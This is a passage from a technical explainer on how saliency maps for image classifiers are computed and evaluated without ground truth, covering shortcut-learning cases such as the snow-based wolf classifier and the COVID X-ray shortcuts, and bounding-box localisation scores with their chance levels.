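# Checking saliency maps of correctly classified images without ground truth

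## What is a saliency map, and why is there no ground truth for it?

A saliency map is an image-sized array of scores for one prediction by an image classifier. Each score estimates how much a pixel or region contributed to the classifier's output for one class, and software usually shows the array as a heatmap over the image. Engineers use saliency maps to debug classifiers, and doctors use them to decide whether to trust a prediction about a scan. A saliency method is the procedure that computes the map. Many methods exist, and two can highlight different places for the same image, classifier and class, with no correct map to compare them against.

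### Logits and probabilities

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class it can name. Its prediction is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $P_c$ is its probability. The division makes every probability depend on all the other classes. In an invented example, the logits are 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "ball", so the probability of "dog" is about 0.87. If a change to the image lowers the cat logit to 1 without changing the other two, the probability of "dog" rises to about 0.96. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits for this reason. Other methods explain the probability, so it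 is worth checking which of the two each map explains before comparing maps.

### How the methods compute their scores

The oldest commonly used methods are designed for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters over an image to produce grids of numbers called feature maps. Later layers combine these grids into logits.

Occlusion is the most direct method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. As a score for position $u$, with $f_c$ standing for the logit or probability of class $c$, this gives

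$$M(u) = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ with a grey square at } u)$$

Occlusion tests whether a network is identifying the object or just using its surroundings, by covering part of the image with a square and measuring how the predicted probabilities change. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. The network must run once for each position of the square, and the map depends on the square's size and colour.

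The input gradient needs only one backward pass. In a linear classifier, the weight on a pixel gives the change in the logit per unit change in that pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit. A colour pixel has three values, so Simonyan and colleagues took the largest derivative in absolute size:

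$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

The resulting maps are noisy. They also measure only the effect of very small changes, and that effect can be zero even where a large change would matter a lot.

Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures by altering the backward pass. It concerns the ReLU, a step in most CNNs that passes positive numbers on and sets negative ones to zero. Suppose a ReLU had input $y$ on the forward pass and receives gradient $R$ on the way back. The ordinary gradient keeps $R$ wherever $y$ was positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, also requires $R$ itself to be positive:

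$$T = R \cdot \mathbb{1}[y>0] \cdot \mathbb{1}[R>0]$$

The result is no longer the gradient of any function, as the method's inventors acknowledged. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, attributed the crisp outlines to a partial reconstruction of the input image, which would appear regardless of the network's output.

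Integrated Gradients deals with the problem of flat spots. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated it with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output climbs from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x=1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the input gets no credit. Their method starts from a reference image $x'$, usually black, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual image $x$:

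$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. The scores add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the image and the reference. This property is called completeness.

Grad-CAM works near the end of the network instead of at the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, averaged the gradient of the logit over all $Z$ cells of each map to get one weight per map, and summed the weighted maps:

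$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

For the networks of that time the result was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software then enlarges to the size of the image. This accounts for the smooth blobs typical of Grad-CAM. HiResCAM, from Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, omits the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

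$$M = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. An invented example shows the difference. Let a feature map have two cells, both with the value 2, and let the gradients be 3 and −1. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and scores both cells 2. HiResCAM scores them 6 and −2, which is correct for a network that ends in a single linear layer, since the second cell does lower the logit. Draelos and Carin proved their guarantee for that kind of network only. If the network first averages each feature map down to one number, as the widely used ResNets do, all gradients within a map are equal and the two methods produce the same picture. Elsewhere the averaging can do real damage: Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found Grad-CAM marking parts of an image that could not affect the output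 at all.

Vision transformers, the main alternative to CNNs, cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a token, a list of numbers. An additional classification token collects information from the patches, and the last layer computes the logits from it. In every layer an attention matrix holds the weights with which each token draws on the others:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

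$Q$ and $K$ are two learned projections of the tokens and $d$ is their length. Each row of $A$ sums to one. The simplest attention map takes the classification token's row in the last layer and lays it back over the patches. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, includes all the layers. It averages each layer's parallel attention matrices into $\bar{A}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ because each token also carries its own content forward, and multiplies the results together:

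$$\hat{A} = 0.5\,\bar{A} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The rollout formula doesn't include the class, so rollout gives the same map for "dog" as for "cat", as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Their method also multiplies matrices across the layers, but it replaces each attention weight with the gradient of the chosen class's output with respect to that weight, multiplied by a relevance score passed back from the output. It then sets any negative products to zero.

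It is also unclear whether attention measures contribution. Abnar and Zuidema removed words one at a time from sentences given to a small six-layer text model and compared the effect on the output with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five. Rollout reached 0.71 at the top layer. These results come from one easy grammatical task in language, and Abnar and Zuidema advised caution in reading the weights.

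### Reliance, faithfulness and plausibility

A model relies on a region of an image if changing that region's content would change the class score. Reliance is therefore counterfactual, since it depends on what the same network would return for a different image. We can investigate it without deciding what the network ought to use.

Faithfulness is how well a saliency map matches what the model actually relies on, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person thinks the evidence should be. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They noted that an explanation can have either property without the other, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

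In medical imaging, a saliency map can be plausible without being faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes a heatmap that highlights a lesion even though disturbing the highlighted region has little effect on the prediction. In the paper's study of a breast MRI classifier, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion in a malignant case shown, so a doctor judging by eye would have had little reason to prefer one method to another. But when the researchers removed highlighted patches across the whole test set, the methods differed substantially.

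The opposite case is a classifier that recognises horses by a copyright watermark, a real failure that Draelos and Carin cite. A faithful map for this classifier marks the watermark in the corner. The map looks broken to anyone who expects it to mark the horse, and nothing else suggests a problem because the prediction is correct. A bounding box, the rectangle a person draws around the labelled object, would also count against the map because it records where the horse is.

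### Why the label does not settle it

The prediction itself has ground truth because a person has labeled the photograph "horse", and anyone can compare the network's answer with that label. Training also compares the network's output probabilities with the label, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. With ordinary image labels, that error doesn't depend on where in the image the evidence came from. A network that gets "horse" from the mane can therefore have the same training error and accuracy as one that gets it from the watermark.

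Every weight and intermediate number in a trained network can be inspected, but the network contains no list of the pixels it used. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and all of them normally enter the calculation, so in that sense the network used every pixel. Singling out some pixels as more important means dividing the credit for the output among inputs that the network has combined in non-linear ways, and there is more than one defensible way to do that.

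Even complete knowledge of a function is not enough to produce a single correct list of its inputs' contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the minimum of two inputs, where $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ rises from 0 to 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because the smaller input determines the output. The Shapley-Shubik method, a rule from economics for sharing costs, gives each input half. They called a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective.

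Early work on saliency mostly relied on visual judgement. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts that the inventors of SmoothGrad, a 2017 method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, assessed maps by eye because there was no ground truth. Selvaraju and colleagues had scored Grad-CAM against bounding boxes, so her statement that nobody had evaluated the earlier methods quantitatively is too strong. But those scores measured where the highlighted area lay, which a plausible but unfaithful map can get right. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished errors in the method from errors in the model or artefacts of altering the image, so they turned to mathematical requirements such as completeness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on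 text models, still describes faithfulness as something researchers can assess only through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

### What a missing pixel looks like

How much a classifier relies on a pixel depends on how the image is changed, and nothing so far specifies which change to make. Measuring what a pixel contributes requires comparing the image with another in which that pixel's information is absent. But an image has no blank value, since even black and grey are colours. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) discusses this as the problem of missingness.

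The consequences are clearest in Integrated Gradients, whose formula multiplies the integrated gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the pixel and the reference. If both are black, this difference is zero, so the pixel's score is zero however strongly the network responds to it.

Consider an invented classifier for crows and a photograph of a black crow on white snow. Let $c$ be the brightness of the crow region and $s$ that of the snow, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the logit for "crow" be $8(s - c)$. The photograph has $c=0$ and $s=1$, so the logit is 8. The classifier relies on both regions: painting the crow white reduces the logit to 0, and so does painting the snow black. Integrated Gradients nevertheless produces these scores:

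| Reference image (invented example) | Score for crow | Score for snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| White | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Mid-grey | 4 | 4 | 8 |

All three rows satisfy completeness, yet a reader would conclude from the first alone that a correct prediction relied entirely on the background, and from the second alone that the classifier worked exactly as it should.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image because it signifies the absence of objects and the network's score for it is close to zero, though they acknowledged that an image of random noise has the same property. The other methods involve a similar choice, but it is often less obvious. Occlusion with a grey square underestimates the importance of a grey object. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM multiply by the feature map's values, which amounts to treating zero as absence. Attention rollout does not compare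 the image with an altered one, so interpreting its scores as estimates of reliance requires a further argument.

In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) examined this problem for Integrated Gradients and called it baseline blindness. Some recent methods use image-generating models to construct an elaborate path from the reference to the image. Changing the path between the same two endpoints can only redistribute credit between pixels, whereas changing the reference can change the total to explain. In their experiments on three datasets and two classifier architectures, the elaborate paths brought no consistent benefit. Averaging straight-line maps over several random-noise references did better, and ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. A dark pixel differs from most of these references, so it can receive credit. In the crow example,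 averaging over references with a mean of mid-grey would give 4 and 4. This removes the worst effect of a black reference, but noise is still a choice of how to represent missing pixels. The deletion and insertion tests among the nine measures depend on the same kind of choice, because they remove pixels from the image.

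## What does a correct prediction tell us about the model's reasons?

A correct prediction doesn't show which part of the image the model relied on. Researchers who compare saliency methods still often discard every misclassified image, for sensible reasons.

The main reason to check only correctly classified images is that a saliency map explains the score of one class, and a misclassified image leaves two to choose from. Suppose a classifier returns "little blue heron" for a photograph of a jay. A map for "heron" would show what led to the mistake, and a map for "jay" would show the evidence for a class that lost. When the prediction and the label agree, there is only one class to explain. The labelled object is also in the picture, so it may be the evidence for the prediction, whereas the jay photograph contains no heron to draw a bounding box around. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in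 *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, kept only correct answers when tuning saliency methods because false predictions would add noise to the scores.

These reasons make the evaluation easier, but they don't mean that the classifier used the object as evidence. Some well-documented classifiers used other evidence instead.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it returned "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without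 snow and a husky with it. Ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow. After the students saw which image regions had contributed to each prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

In all eight correct predictions, the animal and the background supported the same answer, so those eight cannot show whether the model detects wolves or snow. Only the two errors can, and keeping only correct predictions would have removed both. Because the researchers built the flaw in deliberately, the experiment does not measure how common such classifiers are.

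*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of local edge patterns in fixed areas of the image. The Fisher vector classifier had accidentally learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag. Even so, its average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks images of a class above the rest) on horses was 80.45, close to the network's 81.60. Across all 20 classes the gap was much wider, at 59.99 against 72.12.

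To find out what produced the scores, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a saliency method that passes the output back through the model and divides it at each layer among the inputs according to their contributions. The network's map marked the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map marked a tag in the lower left corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs and had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. The researchers then tested the maps by editing images. Removing the tag stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse but barely changed the network's output. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as "horse".

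Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must have had other ways of getting them right. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its maps by similarity and found four patterns: a horse with its rider, the tag in portrait-format pictures, the tag in landscape-format pictures, and the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. A classifier can therefore be right about one class for several different reasons, and checking a few correct predictions may not reveal them all. The same method also showed that the deep network used the strips of padding at the image border, usually plain blue sky, as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this flaw when they looked through the network's maps for all 20 classes.

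In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and their 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore predict the label from any feature that identified an X-ray's source. The networks did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

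Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges and the small letters that distinguish left from right. DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 random swaps of patches the same size had as strong an effect. These figures come from one pair of images, but the fall in performance at other hospitals also suggests that the model relied on cues other than signs of disease.

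DeGrave and colleagues found that a correct prediction at a new hospital can still rely on cues other than signs of the disease, because some of those cues also appear in the new hospital's images. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative X-rays in Spain as well, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. They concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease.

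### How little the filter removes

Filtering for correct predictions removes images where the classifier relied on the background only if it misclassified them. In an invented test set of 1,000 images, suppose the classifier relies on the object in 700 and is right on 95% of them, and relies on the background in the other 300 and is right on 80% of them. Filtering leaves 665 object cases and 240 background cases, so the share of background cases falls from 30% to 26.5%.

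In general, let $b$ be the share of images in which the classifier relies on the background, $a_b$ its accuracy on those images and $a_o$ its accuracy on the rest. The share of background cases among the correct predictions is

$$b_{\text{correct}} = \frac{b\,a_b}{b\,a_b + (1-b)\,a_o}$$

If the two accuracies are equal, the filter doesn't change the share. If the background is more accurate, the filter increases the share, which rises to 30.9% in the same example with $a_b$ at 99%. This is roughly the situation of the COVID-19 networks on their original sources, where a cue that identified the source was almost always right.

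The discarded images are often the more informative ones. In the invented example, 60 of the classifier's 95 errors (63%) are background cases. *NeuronTune* (2025) proves a similar result for a simplified classifier. The proof assumes that a misleading feature agrees with the label in more than three quarters of the samples and is much less noisy than the genuine feature. If the classifier also makes almost no errors on the samples where the misleading feature agrees with the label, more than half of its errors come from the minority where the two disagree.

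The jay mistaken for a heron is a real case from *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026). Its method describes the evidence in words instead of a map, and it returned "wetland habitat" for this photograph. Most of the little blue herons in the training images stand in wetlands, so the paper infers a background correlation. This is plausible, but the paper did not test it by replacing the wetland to see whether the prediction changed. The same words would have raised little suspicion if the image had been a correctly classified heron.

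### Four combinations of map and model

When the model classifies an image correctly, it may have relied on the object or on the background, and the saliency map may highlight either one, which gives four cases.

| | Model relies on the object | Model relies on the background |
|---|---|---|
| **Map on the object** | The map is faithful and looks right | The map is unfaithful but looks right |
| **Map on the background** | The map is unfaithful and looks wrong | The map is faithful but looks wrong |

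A viewer who accepts maps that mark the object and rejects all others will misjudge both cases in the right-hand column, where the model used the snow. If the map marks the wolf, the viewer approves a mistaken map and probably a bad model too. If the map marks the snow, the viewer may blame the saliency method for a fault in the model.

The viewer is right in both cases in the left-hand column. The rate of misjudgement is therefore the share of background cases among the correct predictions, which is 26.5% in the invented example. A better saliency method would not lower it. Real cases are more complicated. A model can rely on both the object and the background. A map can also mark the wrong part of the background, in which case the viewer is right to reject it, but only by luck.

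*AttributionLab* (2023) calls it confirmation bias to accept a map because it marks the expected object. When a map marks something else, *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) notes that the cause could be either a poor method or a flawed model, and that it is hard to tell which. Ribeiro's students correctly blamed the model, but they would have seen much the same picture if the model had recognised a wolf by its face and a faulty method had marked the snow behind it.

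Some evidence suggests that saliency maps make people more likely to accept a prediction. In an experiment in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), people judged whether a classifier's predictions were correct on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs. With Grad-CAM maps, they accepted 89.14% of the correct predictions and rejected only 59.38% of the wrong ones. With the classifier's confidence alone, they accepted 85.62% and rejected 60.80%. On photographs of dog breeds, people with Grad-CAM maps caught 39.47% of the errors, fewer than they would have caught by guessing. The participants judged predictions rather than the reasons for them, so the experiment bears only indirectly on the four cases. But if people struggle to spot wrong predictions with a map, they are unlikely to do better at spotting wrong reasons for correct predictions.

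### Which images an evaluation keeps

Published evaluations choose their images by different rules, and none of the three below tests whether the classifier relied on the object.

Kavak and Wachinger kept only correctly classified images and explained the logit of the true class, which for these images is also the predicted class. Within each dataset, they took the same number of images from every class, such as one from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes or 40 from each of 37 pet breeds. A class that the classifier usually gets wrong therefore counts as much as an easy one, but is represented only by images the classifier got right. They also drew a separate set of images for each classifier, because classifiers get different images right, so a difference between the classifiers' scores may come partly from the images.

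In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) kept images that the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. They combined four photographs into a grid and tested whether a map for one class stayed within the right photograph. This test requires each photograph to contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others, which high confidence makes likely. It doesn't matter whether that evidence is an animal or the snow around it, because both are in the same photograph. Selecting images by confidence would be much less suitable for a test that compares maps with a box around the animal, because the network may have relied on the snow.

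High confidence doesn't guarantee that a prediction rests on sensible evidence either. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. For each picture, they searched for a minimal set of pixels that kept the network's confidence at 99% or more when all the others were masked. These sets covered less than 5% of the picture on average, and people could not make out anything meaningful in them, yet a confidence threshold of 0.99 would have accepted these predictions. The scattered pixels were enough for the network, but it may still have used the rest of the picture when it had all of it.

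Keeping only high-confidence predictions can also raise the scores of saliency methods. Arras and colleagues used a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes, such as what material a certain sphere is made of, and measured the share of each saliency map that lay on the object in question. The average share was 0.85 for LRP and 0.71 for Integrated Gradients over all correct answers, and 0.90 and 0.75 over correct answers with a confidence above 0.99999. Because the threshold changed the scores even though the methods were the same, scores from two papers with different thresholds are not directly comparable.

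*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) explains the true class of each image, whatever the network predicted. All 50,000 ImageNet validation images can therefore be used, including the difficult ones, and every network can be tested on the same set. However, this makes some maps ambiguous in a way that the other rules avoid. The paper's ImageNet network had a top-5 accuracy of 90.1%, so for about one image in ten the true class was not among the five highest-scoring classes. A map for such an image shows the network's evidence for a class it did not predict. If little of that map lies on the object, the saliency method may have missed the evidence there, or the network may have detected hardly any.

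## How is a saliency map scored against a bounding box?

A localisation score measures how much of a saliency map falls inside the bounding box. Researchers use at least five such scores, which can rank the same saliency methods in different orders. None of them measures whether a map is faithful.

Most scores need one non-negative number per pixel, so evaluators often have to convert the map. Integrated Gradients, for example, gives each colour pixel three values, any of which can be negative. Arras and colleagues found no agreed way of merging the three, so they tried ten and reported whichever gave each method its best result. The handling of negative values can matter just as much. Kohlbrenner and colleagues count only positive values, whereas *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.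 Suppose that in a map of 100 pixels, the 20 pixels in the box score 1, one background pixel scores −1 and the other 79 score 0. Counting only positive values puts all of the saliency in the box. Rescaling raises the 79 neutral pixels to 0.5, which reduces the share in the box to 34%.

### The pointing game

The simplest score looks only at the highest pixel of each map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, counted a hit if this pixel lay on an object of the class being explained and a miss otherwise:

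$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

They calculated the accuracy for each class and averaged over the classes. They also accepted a peak up to 15 pixels outside the object, because the coarsest maps in their comparison were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. This margin is generous, since in a 224 by 224 pixel image it expands the accepted area for a 100 by 100 box from 20% of the image to 34%.

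The pointing game rewards a method for putting its peak on the object and doesn't require the map to cover all of it. This suits a classifier that recognises a dog by its face. But the score ignores the precision of the rest of the map, as *CAMERAS* (2021) points out. A map with its peak on the dog and 90% of its saliency on the grass still counts as a hit. The game also needs a peak, which some maps don't have. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) produces masks that are close to all-or-nothing, so it had to add up several masks and blur the result before scoring it.

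*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a stricter version. It takes the highest pixels that together hold a given percentage of the saliency and counts a hit only if all of them lie in the box. Repeating this for different percentages gives a curve, and the score is the area under it. Random maps are very unlikely to pass such a test. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), they scored close to zero at every percentage.

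### The share of saliency inside the box

Another approach is to add up the saliency inside the box and divide by the total. With $M(u)$ for the positive saliency at pixel $u$ and $B$ for the set of pixels in the box, the share is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u \in B} M(u)}{\sum_{u} M(u)}$$

Kohlbrenner and colleagues call this formula the inside-total relevance ratio, Arras and colleagues call it relevance mass accuracy, and *Score-CAM* (2019) calls it the energy-based pointing game.

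This score uses the whole map and penalises saliency on the background. But it depends on the size of each value, so a few extreme pixels can dominate the sum. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, found that this put basic gradient maps first on a ResNet-50, so they rejected the score. The same maps came last among the real methods on the score they used instead, which ignores the size of the values.

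The share also rises with the size of the box. If the box fills 90% of the image, even a map that marks every pixel equally gets 0.9. Kohlbrenner and colleagues therefore also divide the share by $r$, the fraction of the image that the box covers:

$$E_{\text{adj}} = \frac{E}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{pixels in the box}}{\text{pixels in the image}}$$

A uniform map now scores 1 whatever the size of the box. The best possible score is $1/r$, which is 1.25 for a box covering 80% of the image and 100 for a box covering 1%. Small objects therefore affect an average over many images much more. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation came second of nine methods by the plain share, with 0.710 against 0.714 for the winner. By the size-adjusted share it came sixth, with 1.640 against 1.902. Both rankings are valid, but the second depends mostly on performance on small objects, where the methods differed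 most.

### The highest-scoring pixels

Schulz and colleagues preferred a score based on rank. If the box contains $n$ pixels, take the $n$ highest pixels of the map, $T_n$, and find what fraction of them lies in the box:

$$\text{top-}n = \frac{|T_n \cap B|}{n}$$

Arras and colleagues use the same score and call it relevance rank accuracy. Extreme values can't dominate it, since each pixel counts once however high its value. The score is perfect only if the map ranks every pixel in the box above every pixel outside it.

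This requirement is a weakness when the classifier needs only part of the object. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, 2,000 of them in the box, and the map marks 500 of those, all on the dog's face, with zero everywhere else. The share inside the box is 1. The top-$n$ score, however, includes 1,500 more pixels, which must come from the 9,500 tied at zero. If they are chosen at random, about 237 will be in the box, and the score will be about 0.37. In a real map, faint noise usually breaks the ties, so the score can depend largely on pixels that the viewer would barely notice.

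### Overlap after thresholding

The fourth approach turns the map into a box of its own. The evaluator keeps the pixels above a threshold, draws the tightest box $\hat{B}$ around them and compares it with the human box by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap B|}{|\hat{B} \cup B|}$$

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) sets the threshold at 0.5 for its own maps, whose values run from 0 to 1, and counts a success if the IoU is above 0.5. This procedure comes from weakly supervised object localisation, the task of locating objects with a classifier trained only on image labels. It rewards maps that outline the full object, so it penalises a map that highlights only the dog's face even more directly than the top-$n$ score does.

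Scoring a box drawn around the map can give a very different result from the pointing game, as Zhang and colleagues found with their own method, excitation backprop. It passes the class score back through positive weights only, and a contrastive version then subtracts the map for "not this class". With GoogLeNet on PASCAL VOC 2007, the contrastive version scored higher in the pointing game, at 85.1% against 79.3% for the plain one. But when the researchers drew boxes around the maps on ImageNet, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of the images and the plain one on 38.7%.

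The choice of threshold can also affect the ranking. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) argues that a fixed threshold is misleading because the best one depends heavily on the data and the network. It proposes giving each method the threshold that works best for it across the dataset, and averaging the success rates for minimum IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Using several minimums also reduces the problem that a single minimum of 0.5 counts IoUs of 49.9% and 1% equally as failures. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) recommends also reporting the IoU itself. On a benchmark of bird photographs, it contrasts a reported success rate of 98.45%, which makes the task look solved, with an IoU of only 73.12%.

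Some evaluators skip the second box. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, measured what fraction of the area above half the map's maximum lay on the object. A small map that covers only the face can then get a full score. RISE, a method that covers the image with random masks and averages them, weighting each by the class score of the masked image, did fairly well in their pointing game but came last on this measure. Its peaks were often on the object, but its maps had diffuse noise in the background.

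### Chance level

These scores are hard to interpret without the score that an uninformative map would get on the same images. A uniform map scores exactly $r$ on the share inside the box. A randomly placed peak hits the box with probability $r$, or more if the rules allow a margin, and a random ranking of the pixels gives a top-$n$ score of about $r$.

On ImageNet the chance level is high because the objects are large. Kohlbrenner and colleagues cropped the images to squares and found that a uniform map had an average share of 0.547, while the nine real methods scored 0.632 to 0.714. On PASCAL VOC, whose objects are smaller, the uniform map scored 0.322. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* reports shares of 47.76% to 52.43% for six methods on 1,000 random ImageNet images. A reader can't tell whether any of the six did better than chance without the average box size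 for those images.

Objects also tend to be in the middle. Dabkowski and Gal tested two boxes that ignore both the classifier and the content of the image, and compared them with published results for maps of GoogLeNet:

| Box or saliency method | Localisation error on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7% |
| LRP | 57.8% |
| CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM | 48.1% |
| Centred box covering half the image | 46.3% |
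| Input gradient | 41.7% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's method | 36.9% |

The centred box beat two real saliency methods, and even the whole image succeeded 40.3% of the time. The whole image's IoU with a human box is $r$, so the human box must have filled more than half of the picture in about two images out of five.

The pointing game has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, while LRP scored 68.1% with one of their networks. On COCO, a dataset of more crowded scenes, the centre scored only 27.7%. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* uses a blurred spot in the centre of the image as its baseline. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) explains that different thresholds turn such a spot into centred boxes of different sizes, so a well-chosen threshold produces a box that fits the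 typical object.

The corners of the box can inflate a score too, because few objects are rectangular. An oval object that touches all four sides of its box fills only about 79% of it, leaving background in the corners. A map that marked only these corners would still have a share of 1. *Score-CAM* acknowledges that object outlines would be more accurate than boxes. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, also found many boxes that were too big or missed relevant objects.

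Papers often exclude images with large boxes. Schulz and colleagues kept only images whose boxes covered less than 33% of the picture, which left 11,849 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On these, random maps had a top-$n$ score of 0.167, compared with 0.465 for Grad-CAM on the ResNet-50. *Score-CAM* set the limit at 50%, and Wang and colleagues, who used 1,500 correctly classified images, set it at 80%. Zhang and colleagues reported separate results for images where the objects covered less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class was present. The score for pointing at the centre dropped from 69.5% to 42.6% on these images, so the filter reduced the centre's advantage but did not remove it. *SUNY* (2023) kept every correctly classified image with a single box, whatever the box's size. Because the chance level differs with each rule, we can't compare a share of 0.5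 in one of these papers with the same share in another.

### Energy lift

Filtering by size throws away images, and the images that remain still have boxes of different sizes. The alternative is to compare each map with the chance level for its own image. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, did this in an audit of saliency maps for mammography classifiers, using a score called the energy lift. It compares the saliency per pixel inside the marked area with the saliency per pixel outside:

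$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{E'/r}{(1-E')/(1-r)}, \qquad E' = \frac{E + 0.01\,r}{1.01}$$

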